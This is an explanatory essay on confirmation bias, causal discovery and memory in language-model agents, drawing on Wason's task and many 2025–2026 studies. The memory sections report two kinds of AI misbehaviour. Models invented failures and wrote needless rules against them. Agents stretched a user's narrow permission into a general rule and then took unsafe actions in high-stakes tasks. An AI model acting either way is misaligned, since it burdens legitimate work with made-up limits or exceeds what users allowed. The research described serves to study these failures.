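The experiment gave students some reason to test too little, because Wason had asked them to use as few triples as possible and they could reliably find out whether a rule was right by announcing it. He doubted that even those who announced several wrong rules were using announcements as tests, since it is not difficult to test a rule by proposing a triple that breaks it. The 13 students who made exactly one wrong announcement seemed very surprised to be wrong, and ten of them got the rule right at the next attempt. They evidently knew how to test a rule but had lacked a reason to doubt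 their first one.

### When looking for a "yes" is sensible

Psychologists came to call this behaviour confirmation bias. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, replied that it is often a sound strategy. They called it positive testing, which means trying cases where the hypothesis predicts a "yes". Whether it can expose a mistake depends on how the hypothesis relates to the truth. Here are three tests of the hypothesis "increasing in twos" under two possible true rules:

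| Triple | Hypothesis predicts | Answer if the rule is "increasing" | Answer if the rule is "consecutive even numbers" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6-8-10 | yes | yes | yes |
| 1-3-5 | yes | yes | **no** |
| 2-4-7 | no | **yes** | no |

The answers in bold refute the hypothesis. If the true rule is "increasing", as it was in Wason's experiment, no number of positive tests can refute the hypothesis. If the true rule is "consecutive even numbers", only positive tests can, because every triple that doesn't increase in twos also breaks the true rule.

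Klayman and Ha argued that positive tests are usually more likely to expose a mistake when what is being explained is rare. Suppose that 100 people in 10,000 have an illness, and that a doctor's hypothesis also picks out 100 people, 40 of them correctly. It wrongly includes 60 healthy people and misses 60 ill ones. Examining someone the hypothesis picked out (a positive test) reveals a mistake 60% of the time. Examining someone it did not pick out (a negative test) does so only 0.6% of the time, because the 60 missed cases are scattered among 9,900 people. In general, if the hypothesis picks out the right number of cases and these make up a share p of the total, a positive test is (1 − p)/p times as likely as a negative test to reveal a mistake.

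This argument requires the hypothesis to cover about as many cases as the true rule, and in Wason's task it covered far too few. If the numbers are drawn from a wide range, about one random triple in six is increasing, but hardly any increase in twos. A student who proposed eight random triples would therefore have had about a 77% chance of refuting "increasing in twos".

The same distinction applies to causes. A learner who keeps pressing the button may discover that it sometimes fails to open the door, but has to leave the button alone to find out whether the door opens anyway.

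People can also reach the right answer by positive testing if they have two hypotheses to test. Klayman and Ha describe a 1980 experiment by Tweney and colleagues, who called increasing triples "DAX" and all others "MED" instead of answering yes or no. Participants made even fewer negative tests than usual but did much better, because they looked for examples of MED as well as DAX.

### Language models and Wason's task

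In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri and colleagues gave language models a version of Wason's task. They count eleven models, three of which appear twice, with extended reasoning on and off. Each played 80 test episodes, alternating between guessing the rule and testing a triple for up to 45 rounds per episode. An episode counted as a success if any guess was right, so a model could succeed without identifying that guess as correct.

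Success rates ranged from 6% to 78% across models and prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, finding the rule 73% of the time under the ordinary instructions and 78% with extra advice. Models that ran more tests that conflicted with their current guess generally found the rule more often, and the same was true of Wason's students.

The researchers tried two kinds of advice developed for people. One prompt told the model to pick a feature of the last triple and try a triple with the opposite feature. The other used the DAX and MED labels. Jhaveri and colleagues report that such prompts raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%, but those figures match only the six cases with extended reasoning. In the five without it, the average rose from about 19% to 25% with the advice about opposites and fell to 13% with the two labels. Models that could not reason before answering may have been unable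 to make much use of the advice.

Extended reasoning also helped under the ordinary instructions, but not by producing more tests that conflicted with the current guess:

| Model | Success without extended reasoning | Success with it | Conflicting tests per agreeing test, without | Conflicting tests per agreeing test, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 21% | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% | 34% | 0.72 | 0.19 |
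| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 41% | 0.50 | 0.14 |

All three models found more rules while a smaller share of their tests conflicted with their current guesses. This may be because a model considering several rules can distinguish between some of them with a triple that fits its current guess. The model may also draw better conclusions from the same answers. Wason's ratio is therefore a rough guide to how well a learner is testing, and the number of explanations each test could eliminate would be a better guide.

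To get models to test this way without being reminded, the researchers recorded the tests that Qwen3 models chose when given the advice about opposites, then trained the same models to imitate those tests without the advice. They checked for transfer with a blicket game that added a third kind of rule to the usual OR and AND rules, such as the machine responding only to an odd number of blickets. With extended reasoning, Qwen3-32B solved 57% of these games before training and 86% when given the advice. Training on number rules also improved its results, but by less than the advice did. The smaller Qwen3-8B also got better at correcting its own mathematics. When told that an answer was wrong and allowed up to five more attempts, it solved 60% of the problems in one competition set, up from 33% before training.

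Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026) gave newer models a similar test in *FALSIFYBENCH*, using words instead of numbers because models have probably read about the 2-4-6 task. A player might see "pocketed bat", "skimmer" and "tarsius glis", suspect that the rule is "vertebrates", and need to discover that it is actually "animals". GPT-5.2-Chat solved 75% of 100 games and GPT-5-Nano solved 12%. Across the 12 models tested, those that relied more on positive tests tended to solve fewer games (rank correlation −0.78).

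Part of this correlation follows from the design, since the researchers chose examples to suggest overly narrow rules, which positive tests can't refute. Failure also had causes other than a lack of negative tests. In 92% of the games that GPT-5.2-Chat lost, it had considered a rule about spelling, such as "all the words begin with the same letter". Better tests would not have been enough unless it also thought of the right kind of rule.

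### What interventions add to data

A causal learner faces a harder version of this problem, because some pairs of explanations predict the same observations. Suppose a lamp, a relay and a motor tend to come on together. The lamp might trigger the relay through a light sensor, and the relay might then start the motor. Or the relay might switch on both the lamp and the motor. If timing gives no clue, these two arrangements can produce the same correlations, however much data the learner collects. But if the learner turns on the lamp by hand, the motor will start only under the first arrangement.

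Roy and Parbhoo (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, argue that language models have a further difficulty with data. Their models read a list of correlations and judged whether a causal claim followed from it. Two such problems can be almost identical in wording and still need opposite answers. For a learner that judges new cases by their similarity to old ones, Roy and Parbhoo prove that the difference between its scores for two answers is at most

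Bκ√(2δ)

where δ is how dissimilar the two cases are and B and κ limit the size of the learner's weights and of its representations. As the number of variables grows, δ shrinks towards zero, and so does the learner's ability to tell the answers apart.

The theorem applies to training that hardly changes a model's internal features, so it does not prove that every language model must fail. Roy and Parbhoo illustrate it with two arrangements like those of the lamp and the relay. No method could distinguish these arrangements using correlations alone, so the example shows a limit of the data rather than of language models.

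Their remedy takes the final judgment away from the model. The model lists candidate causal structures, and ordinary code then finds the question with the highest expected information gain, such as "Would the motor change if someone set the lamp?" The model answers, the code updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, and the process stops when one candidate is almost certain. With this procedure, the score of the model GLM-5.1 on a standard set of problems rose from 34.2 to 93.2 out of 100. If the model answers each question wrongly with probability η, Roy and Parbhoo say that the number of rounds needed for n candidates is

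log n / log((1 − η)/η)

rounded up. This is too optimistic. For eight candidates and an error rate of 10%, the formula gives a single round, although one yes/no answer cannot separate eight possibilities.

More importantly, this procedure involves no interventions. The model answers from the same list of correlations, so the improvement comes from dividing a hard question into easier ones and keeping careful track of the answers. It is good evidence that this method helps, but it is little evidence of what models learn from real experiments.

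In *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark*, Deb, Shah and Krishnan (2026) let models intervene on simulated systems of four to seven variables. They scored each causal map from 0 to 100 for how well its arrows matched the true ones. Random maps scored 23.6. The PC algorithm, a classical method that infers arrows from patterns of statistical independence, scored 13.6 from observation alone and 42.7 with a simple rule for choosing interventions. GPT-5.4 scored 22.6 without interventions and 22.9 with them, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 36.1 to 31.7.

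The interventions were informative, since they tripled the classical method's score, but they did not help the models. The models also drew too many arrows. With interventions, about two thirds of the classical method's arrows were right, compared with just over a third of the models'. Deb and colleagues present the results as a calibration of their test. The conditions were hard for a language model, which had to read small tables of noisy numbers and could not write code. In the crystal laboratory described earlier, Yang and colleagues found that agents drew more accurate maps when they combined observation with intervention, and that making them check their hypotheses against their data made them less likely to stop too soon.

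### Where current agents stop

Stronger models now choose informative experiments much of the time. In *ACED*, Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave agents simulated production systems, such as greenhouses and data centres, whose output had dropped. Each system had about 25 controls. The agent could run 15 experiments and use code to analyse the results before recommending a repair. The researchers assigned the controls' causal roles at random, so an agent could not rely on what it knew about greenhouses. The table shows how many of 54 investigations reached each stage in one run.

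| Model | Tested a true cause by itself | Tested it in the direction that helps | Tried a repair that works | Recommended one | Also explained the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94% | 89% | 50% | 50% | 41% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91% | 87% | 44% | 50% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 17% |

The two GPT-6 models nearly always isolated a real cause. When they failed, they had usually missed the right dose or a second control that the repair also needed. Claude Opus 5.5 more often failed to test a real cause in the helpful direction. Correlations can hide that direction or even reverse it.

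No model repaired more than 6% of the systems in which two independent causes each explained part of the loss. Fixing one cause improves the output, and agents rarely recommended fixing both. Results were better on systems where two controls work mainly in combination, as in an AND rule. GPT-6 Astra repaired 61% of those systems and Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 3%, a much larger gap than on most other kinds of system.

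A simple program repaired 51% of the systems, almost as many as the best agent, GPT-6 Astra, which averaged 53%. The program ranked the controls by their correlation with the output and tested the most promising ones. It probably did well partly because it kept all its data, while the agents normally saw only the latest result, their own notes and whatever they chose to recompute. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra its full history, the share of systems that it both repaired and explained rose from 41% to 56%.

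A good test is also wasted if the learner ignores the result. This rarely happened in *ACED*, where agents that had tried a working repair later recommended it 95% of the time. But *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) reports that agents ignored evidence in 68% of recorded investigations and revised a belief after a refutation in only 26%. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), an agent that worked by planning spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on stating and updating a belief, though it may have revised its beliefs without writing this down.

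### When another test is not worth making

Every test takes at least some time, and its result may not change what the learner does. Suppose four tests have narrowed the 1,000 switches down to 63, all on one fuse. The learner still needs almost six bits of information to identify the switch that controls the lamp. But if it only wants the lamp off and nothing else depends on that fuse, it can pull the fuse and stop testing.

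The inequality for an animal deciding whether to hide also applies to tests. A test that would reveal and prevent a mistake is worth running when the probability of the mistake, multiplied by the loss it would cause, exceeds the loss from running the test. A learner that is 98% sure should therefore run the test only if a mistake would cause more than 50 times as much loss as the test. A less reliable test is worth less. For the robot, a useless press wastes a second, so it shouldn't wait ten minutes to rule out a timer if it needs the door only once. The same wait could be worthwhile if the robot will use the door a thousand times, or if the next green button might set off a fire alarm.

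The best test also depends on which mistake the tester most wants to avoid. In Klayman and Ha's example, a personnel director who mainly wants to avoid hiring incompetent people should check the applicants who seem competent, which is a positive test. A doctor who mainly wants to avoid missing a case of a serious infectious disease should check people who seem healthy, even though most of those checks will find nothing.

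In *ACED*, the share of systems that Claude Opus 5.5 both repaired and explained rose by 13 percentage points when it could run 30 experiments instead of 15. Whether that gain justifies doubling the number of experiments depends on the resources each one takes and the harm a broken greenhouse would cause.

A learner with a false causal model may also misjudge the risk of testing it. The tribe with the sunrise ritual thinks that skipping it once would stop the sun from rising, so the test never seems worth the risk to them, even though it would do no harm.

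## How agents turn one outcome into a written rule

A language model does not normally remember one session in the next. To compensate, developers have an agent write notes, called lessons, about its past runs and read them before later ones. Lessons let an agent improve without changing the underlying model, but they can also preserve a false causal model long after the event that produced it.

Suppose the robot at the office door can write lessons. It presses the green button, the door slides open, and it writes down what it has learned. The next morning, a new session reads the lesson in front of another door. This session never saw the first door, so it can't tell how little evidence the lesson rests on. An error can enter at each step:

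| Step | At the office door | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining the outcome | The robot credits the button | Attribution: a timer opened the door |
| Writing the explanation down | "The button opens the door" | Wording: the robot had some doubt, but the sentence has none |
| Making the lesson general | "Green buttons open doors" | Loss of scope: the robot has seen one button |
| Reading the lesson later | The new session presses a green fire alarm | Reuse: the session treats the lesson as established |

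Attributing an outcome to particular actions is difficult because a run may contain dozens of them but often ends with a single label, success or failure. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* that the writer of a lesson then has to guess which actions mattered and under what conditions.

*The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) gives two reasons why reuse can make the other errors worse. First, a stored mistake, unlike an ordinary one, outlasts the session and comes back whenever the agent retrieves it. Second, the agent's actions produce its next records. If the robot now presses a button at every door, each door that opens will add another record supporting the lesson.

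Early agents sometimes got stuck on a lesson unrelated to their task. *Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) examined old logs of GPT-3.5 playing a text game of household tasks. In one task, the agent had to put a cooled mug in a coffee machine. After its first failure, it wrote a note about a tomato and a microwave, and it repeated this mistake in all 14 of its notes, although the game restated the task before every attempt. GPT-4o mini, a newer model, always named the right object, but current models still make subtler mistakes.

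### A lesson from one chance failure

*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) measured how far one chance outcome can change a later decision through the lesson drawn from it. Each of the study's 256 invented situations had a recurring task, such as exporting sales records, and two tools that could do it. The tools cost the same, but a log of each tool's last 180 to 365 runs showed that one succeeded 80–93% of the time and the other 50–70%.

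In each situation, a scripted agent read the log, picked a tool and either succeeded or hit a temporary error. The researcher assigned the outcome, so it was not evidence of whether the choice had been sensible. One of 11 models then wrote a lesson about the run, using instructions from ReasoningBank, a published memory system. A fresh session of the same model saw the full log, the result of the previous run and one memory item, and chose a tool for the next run.

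When the better tool had just failed and the memory item was the lesson from that failure, the models chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time. They did so only 0.4% of the time when the memory item was an irrelevant note or a lesson the model had written after the same tool succeeded. All of these sessions included the same log and the same report of the failure.

The failure was very weak evidence. In one example from the paper, the better tool had succeeded in 202 of 240 runs and the other in 145 of 240. One more failure lowers the better tool's success rate from 84.2% to 83.8%, still far above the other's 60.4%. The lesson added no evidence, because the model that wrote it had seen only the same log and the same failure. A session that treats the lesson as further evidence counts one failure twice. It might not detect the double counting, because Nakayashiki told it only that its memory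 items came from earlier runs.

The main measure in the study is an interaction, which subtracts any effect that the previous outcome has without the lesson. In percentage points, it is

(11.6 − 0.1) − (0.4 − 0.1) = 11.2

The first bracket is the rise in worse choices after a failure when the session reads the matching lesson, and the second is the same rise when it reads the irrelevant note. In half of the situations, the log included a statement that failures were independent one-off events. The interaction was 4.2 points in those situations and 18.1 points in the rest.

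Switching tools is clearly a mistake only where the log included that statement. Without it, it might be reasonable to suspect that the better tool had broken. In the example above, switching would be the better choice if the chance of a lasting fault were more than about 28%, because (1 − 0.28) × 84.2% is roughly 60.4%. But the models were also told that both tools were working that day, and those with the irrelevant note almost never switched. So the lesson made the models act on the possibility of a fault, which they otherwise almost never did.

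The lesson had this effect only when sessions were also told that the previous run had failed. When the previous run had succeeded, sessions that read the failure lesson chose the worse tool only 0.2% of the time. Nakayashiki did not test a memory item that only restated the failure, so some of the effect may come from repeating the failure and the rest from the lesson's advice.

### Why lucky successes did less harm

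In other runs, the scripted agent chose the worse tool and succeeded by luck, which is closer to what Skinner thought had happened to his pigeons. The lesson from these runs had almost no effect. Models chose the worse tool 0.4% of the time with the lesson and 0.3% with an irrelevant note, and the interaction was 0.2 points. DeepSeek V4 Pro was a partial exception. It chose the worse tool eight times in 256 after reading the lesson and never after reading the irrelevant note.

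The log probably explains much of this. Someone who reads that a tool has failed in 95 of its last 240 runs has good reason to distrust one success. Neither the robot at the door nor the pigeons had such a record. So the result doesn't show that an agent with only one run to learn from would be equally unlikely to be misled by a lucky success.

The writing instructions may have contributed too. After a failure, ReasoningBank tells the model to think about why the run failed and to prefer "concrete, actionable recovery procedures". This assumes that the agent did something wrong, when here it was only unlucky. *Phantom Guardrails* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found a more extreme effect of such assumptions. When asked to improve the software around an agent that had made no errors, models sometimes invented errors and wrote rules against them. With a single request, this happened only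 when the instruction presupposed failures and two other conditions also held.

Nakayashiki quotes several lessons that changed a later choice. Qwen 3.8 Max wrote that if one backup tool fails, the agent should try the other "in the same run". The advice was sensible and limited to the same run, but in the next session the agent applied it at the start of a new run and chose the worse tool. Grok 4.7 drew a worse lesson from one unlucky run, writing that "Historical success rate is a weak tie-break, not a health check".

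The table shows how often each model chose the worse tool after the better one failed by chance. The last two columns come from lessons the models wrote under different instructions.

| Model | Standard instructions | With advice on judging decisions | One instruction for every outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% |
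| GPT-6 Luna | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.1% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0% | 0.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% |
| Average | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% |

Three of the models never chose the worse tool. In one of its lessons, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote that "One failure is expected variance" and advised keeping the better tool. Each model read only its own lessons, so the study can't show whether a model avoided the worse tool because it wrote good lessons or because it was sceptical of the lessons it read.

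The three-sentence advice on judging decisions told the writer to ask whether the choice had been sound given what the agent knew at the time, and not to treat one outcome as proof either way. The single instruction was the same after successes and failures and allowed the writer to say that nothing needed to change. This instruction reduced the average more than the advice did, but neither clearly helped Mistral Large 4. Every failure in the study was due to chance, so a writer that always recommended no change would score perfectly but would miss a tool that had really broken.

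Nakayashiki also planted a note that told the models, without giving a reason, to use the worse tool on every run. Kimi K3 never followed it in 1,024 answers, and Grok 4.7 followed it four times. Both were much more likely to follow a bad lesson of their own, perhaps because it came with a plausible explanation.

### Thirty hours on an island

The models in *Lessons from Luck* read one lesson once, while the agents in *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) built up their own notes over a much longer period. The MIT researchers put 13 copies of an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 on separate simulated islands for 30 hours each, with no assigned goal. Each agent could walk, jump, and pick up, place or throw objects. Every hour, the island reset and the agent began a new session with only its files carried over.

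The notes were useful in later one-hour tests. Experienced agents put an average of 10.3 objects on top of the island's highest point, compared with 3.5 for new agents. Eight of the 13 experienced agents built more than two five-block towers, as did two of the 13 new agents. The island starts with 12 blocks, so building a third tower requires knowing that throwing a certain rock hard produces more blocks. When the researchers erased every mention of this trick from one agent's files, its average fell from six towers to two, but its results on the other tests did not change.

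Six agents also discovered that a block flies much higher if the agent throws it in mid-jump, which the simulator's designers had not known. One agent noticed an unusually long throw and guessed that the block inherits the thrower's speed. It then predicted that a throw made while falling would be shorter, and a test confirmed this.

Other notes were false, such as Agent 7's note that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. Placing works well, and Agent 7 was among the weakest tower builders in the experienced group. Two agents in that group built towers of only four blocks, shorter than any new agent's. Erasing the false belief from Agent 7's files significantly increased the height of its tallest tower. The comparison used only five runs of each version, but the improvement came on the task that the belief should have affected.

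In another case, an agent concluded that a ring flew farther than other objects because its stable shape gave it an aerodynamic advantage, although the simulator does not model aerodynamics. The agent had compared measurements that were not comparable, then invented an explanation for a difference that did not exist. Its knowledge of real rings probably made it more convincing.

The belief about stacking was more damaging because it discouraged the agent from trying the action that would have refuted it. One agent had similarly recorded as fact that the rock could not be placed, but it later tried again at a greater height and succeeded, which helped it reach the island's highest point. Cloos and colleagues suggest that agents could share their notes, since different agents recorded different false beliefs. This should help with unusual mistakes like Agent 7's, but less with mistakes that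 every copy of a model tends to make.

### Lessons that lose their conditions

A lesson can be true where the agent learned it and misleading elsewhere. *The Trap of Trajectory* gives an example from the household game that Dixit and colleagues studied. When the task is to heat something, the agent retrieves old notes that mention the microwave, and the right action is to go to the microwave. The task causes both the retrieval and the right action. If the agent instead learns to go to the microwave whenever its notes mention one, it will sometimes go there when it has nothing to heat.

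The paper tests this kind of false link and two others. In one, the common cause is missing from the records, such as a preference the user never stated. In the other, how the agent selects what to store makes unrelated things appear connected, much as the returning drones misled agents about antennas.

Memory increased both accuracy and the use of false links. On household tasks, four memory systems raised the accuracy of the model Qwen3.6-27B from 52% to between 64% and 86%. On test questions designed to trigger a false link with an unrecorded cause, the share of answers that relied on the link rose from 7% to between 62% and 77%. Some increase was unavoidable, because a model without memory has no stored link to follow. These questions don't measure how often such links mislead agents in ordinary use. But the systems retrieve notes by how well they match the current situation, and a misleading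 note can match as well as a useful one.

The paper's remedy, CAMEL, takes the numerical representation of each stored note and subtracts what it has in common with other notes from the same step, so that shared circumstances count for less when the agent searches its memory. With one memory system, this reduced reliance on links with a recorded common cause from 42% to 23% and raised accuracy from 83% to 91%. CAMEL changes which notes the agent reads, but it can't check whether they are true.

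Permissions and preferences can lose their conditions too. In Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), *The Memory Trap*, users told agents to stop asking for confirmation during minor coding chores. The agents often recorded this as a general rule, and 93% of 599 notes were broader than what the user had said. With such notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 took unsafe actions in 66–81% of simulated high-stakes tasks, versus under 1% without memory. These notes record what a user allows, so they are not false causal models. Raw transcripts also increased unsafe actions, so an agent can overlook a condition even when the record includes it, as Qwen did with its backup tools.

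### Copying past runs

Some agents store whole runs and use the most similar ones as examples for new tasks. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied three such agents, which answered questions about medical records, planned a car's path and identified attacks on a network. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o mini. The more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output. This helps when the stored run was right, but it also carries errors from wrong runs into new tasks.

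A simple calculation shows how errors could build up. Suppose an agent makes a new mistake on 10% of tasks, always copies any mistake in the example it retrieves, and stores the result as an example for the next task. After n such steps, the chance of a wrong answer is

1 − 0.9ⁿ

This is 41% after five steps and 65% after ten. Real agents don't copy every error, but Xiong and colleagues found that two of the three agents did worse when they stored everything than when they added nothing to their starting examples. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed correctly.

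| Runs added to memory | Medical records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| All | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Those a language model judged good | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Those that agreed with the known answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

The best results relied on known answers, which an agent doing real work usually lacks. When the researchers also used the language model's judgments to delete old runs, accuracy at identifying network attacks fell from 60.7% to 53.1%. Using the known answers to delete runs instead raised accuracy from 63.3% to 67.7%.

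In the version published in 2026, Xiong and colleagues report that some runs that seem correct are of little use as examples, or even misleading. They suggest judging a stored run by how well the agent does on later tasks when it uses that run. This could expose a lesson that succeeded for the wrong reason, if the later tasks differ in whatever made it succeed.

### Rewriting the notes

An agent can't keep adding notes forever, so many systems have the model merge and rewrite them as new experience arrives. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* that this can damage notes even when the original experience was sound.

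In the clearest test, GPT-5.4 first solved 19 visual puzzles without memory. It then wrote notes on the same puzzles with the correct solutions in front of it, updating the notes after each puzzle. After repeated rounds, it could solve only about 54% of them. The paper's main text and data show that 54% is the share it solved, although the abstract gives it as the share it failed. When GPT-5.4 wrote its notes from all the puzzles at once, it still solved every one.

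The drop from 100% looks especially steep because the researchers chose puzzles the model had just solved. In a broader test with 33 puzzles and ten repetitions, the model solved an average of 58.5% per attempt without memory. With notes, it solved 55.1% after one pass through the puzzles and 38.5% after ten. That final score is 20 percentage points below the average without memory, which is still a large loss. Wrong attribution can't easily explain it, since the model had the correct solutions throughout.

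Zhang and colleagues describe three ways that rewriting goes wrong. The model groups experiences that do not belong together, drops the conditions under which a lesson applies, or fits its lesson too closely to a narrow set of examples. In the household game, for instance, lessons about picking up an object and putting it somewhere interfered with tasks that required cleaning the object first.

The researchers changed the process one piece at a time to find out which part did the most damage. GPT-5.4 scored 43.2% when it rewrote its notes in place, 64.0% when it could add and delete notes but not edit them, and 70.0% when it could only add notes, without seeing the old ones. It scored 76.6% with the original records and no written lessons. So the model lost some information the first time it summarised a record, and more when it revised the summary.

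Newer models that managed their own notes improved at first and then got worse:

| Model | No memory | Highest score with notes | Score after 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Scores can be expected to fall somewhat from their highest point, because the highest score is often partly luck. Compared with having no memory, which is a more reliable baseline, the notes eventually hurt GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, made no difference to GLM 5.2 and still helped Claude Sonnet 5.

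The order of an agent's experiences also matters. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) re-tested two systems that learn through notes. In one case, shuffling the tasks turned an expected gain of 1.5% into a loss of 4.5%. Some notes contained plausible advice that did not fit the setting, such as using a programming interface when the agent could use only a web browser.

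### Keeping the evidence behind a lesson

If summaries lose information, an agent could keep the original record and return to it when a lesson seems doubtful. Lee and colleagues built WikiTrace, a system that links each lesson to the full record of the run it came from and to an explanation of why that run succeeded or failed. The agent reads all the lessons first and is instructed to open the linked record if a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another lesson or comes from a failed run.

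To find out why memory sometimes makes an agent fail, they first had a language model examine 355 failures on tasks that the agent had solved three times out of three without memory. The model traced 52% of the failures to a note that the agent had followed. The most common fault, found in 20% of all the failures, was that the note was wrong. For example, a note in the household game about examining an object under a lamp stated that the task was complete once the object was beside the lit lamp, although the run the note was based on contradicted this. The model found no link to memory in the other 48% of failures, some of which were probably due to chance.

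Across eight sets of tasks, the agent averaged 79.5 out of 100 without memory, 87.0 with lessons alone and 90.2 with lessons linked to their records. Lee and colleagues also measured how often an agent failed a task that it usually solved without memory. This happened 6.5% of the time with lessons alone, 4.5% with linked lessons and 9.7% when the agent ran again without memory, so even the unlinked lessons prevented more of these failures than they caused. The agents followed the links in 44% of runs on hard tasks and 22% on easy ones.

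An agent that can check a lesson may still not act on what it finds. The models in *Lessons from Luck* had the full log, and *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026) describes an agent that recognised the right answer and still followed a false memory. A record also contains only what the first session observed. If the robot linked its lesson to a video of the office door, a later session would see one press and one opening. It could tell that "green buttons open doors" was too general, but the video would not show the timer.

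## Whether background knowledge and retrieval correct the error

The building's maintenance manual may well mention the timer, so a robot that looked the door up could correct its mistake without running any experiment. An agent could get such a correction from four places:

| Source | What it might supply at the office door | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge in the model's weights, from training | Some automatic doors run on timers | It doesn't cover this particular door |
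| A retrieved document | The manual lists a timer for this door | The robot has to search for it |
| The agent's own records | The door also opened at 9:10 and 9:20 | The robot must have written this down |
| A fact supplied at the moment of error | "The timer opened the door" | Someone has to know it already |

For background knowledge or retrieval to correct a false causal model, the relevant fact must exist somewhere, and the agent must find it, see that it bears on the case, give it more weight than what it already believes, and act on its new belief. If each of these five steps succeeds 90% of the time once the earlier ones have succeeded, the correction succeeds only about 59% of the time.

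Whether a retrieved fact should outweigh a belief depends on how reliable the fact's source is. Suppose the robot is 98% sure that the button controls the door, a timer is the only alternative, and the manual lists a timer for this door. If manuals list 95% of real timers and wrongly list one for 1% of other doors, the robot's confidence in the button should fall to 34%. If they wrongly list one for 5% of other doors, its confidence should fall only to 72%. So a robot that reads the right answer and still favors the button may be reasoning well.

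### Knowledge as a cause of error

A model's weights always contain the background knowledge, but that knowledge can also cause the error. Knowledge that buttons beside doors usually open them led the robot to press the button.

Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes an error that wasted more time, made while Gemini 2.5 Pro was playing the original version of Pokémon. A thirsty guard blocks the player's way. In later remakes, the player has to bring him an item called TEA, which doesn't exist in the original. At several points the model became convinced that it needed the TEA, and it spent many hours looking for it or trying to give it to the guard. It was applying accurate knowledge of the remakes to the original game, much as GPT-5.5 played an unfamiliar puzzle as if it were Breakout.

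Hours of failure may have done little to correct this belief because an unsuccessful search is weak evidence against it. If a player is 90% sure that an item exists and searches a quarter of the places where it could be, finding nothing should lower that confidence only to 87%.

The software around the model included a critic, a second instance of Gemini that reviewed the game every 25 turns and tried to point out hallucinations, according to a passage of the report reproduced in *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026). Yet the report attributes some of the model's fixations to this critic, which had the same training and so probably the same mistaken memories. In a second run, the prompt included an instruction to play as if new to the game and to disregard any knowledge of its events and item locations. This seems to have worked at least partly, since the model avoided several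 earlier errors. But such an instruction also makes the model disregard true knowledge, which the report says can help a great deal.

In other cases, knowledge rules out an absurd cause. *Multi-Field Hybrid Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Maritime Accident Root Cause Analysis* (2026) describes a language model that had to explain an explosion on a ship with an intoxicated crew. The model blamed alcohol vapours. If it meant vapours from the crew, basic chemistry excludes this, because even a very drunk person's breath contains dozens of times less alcohol than it would need to burn. When the model was given records of similar accidents, it correctly identified ignited propane. Its training data probably contained enough chemistry to reject the first explanation, but the model didn't apply that knowledge until retrieval pointed to a better one. The researchers chose this case as an illustration,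 so it doesn't show how often retrieval has this effect.

A model can also have a newer fact in its weights and still answer with an older one. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) examined questions on which four open-weight models gave an outdated answer even though the researchers could elicit the newer one. Adding a date to the start of the prompt recovered the newer fact in 61–81% of these cases. The researchers' automatic detector for such conflicts performed near chance, so it is hard to tell when a model needs the date.

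### Prior knowledge and unlisted causes

*Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* found that most models allow less than people do for unmentioned causes. It also tested how prior knowledge affects causal judgments by removing it. The models answered 11 questions about an effect with two possible causes, which 48 undergraduates had answered in an earlier study. The original stories came from economics, sociology and the weather. In half of the conditions, the researchers replaced the meaningful names with random strings, so that knowing about economics, for example, couldn't help. They also added irrelevant sentences to some prompts and asked for either an immediate number or step-by-step reasoning, which made eight conditions.

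The questions gave no base rates and so had no correct answers, so the researchers measured how well a single causal model fit each participant's judgments. They used the noisy-OR rule, in which causes act independently, and estimated the average strength of the two stated causes, m, and the chance that something unmentioned produces the effect, b. The difference m − b is close to 1 for someone who assumes that the stated causes almost always produce the effect and that almost nothing else does.

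Gemini 2.5 Pro scored close to 1, and its answers changed little across the eight conditions, with or without familiar names or irrelevant text. Irrelevant text made many other models less consistent, especially when the names were random strings, which suggests that familiar content partly protected them. Reasoning step by step usually restored much of the consistency.

A learner that considers only the causes it already knows about can become too confident in them, like the learner at the blicket detector that never thought of a hidden operator. It also has no reason to look for other causes in a manual.

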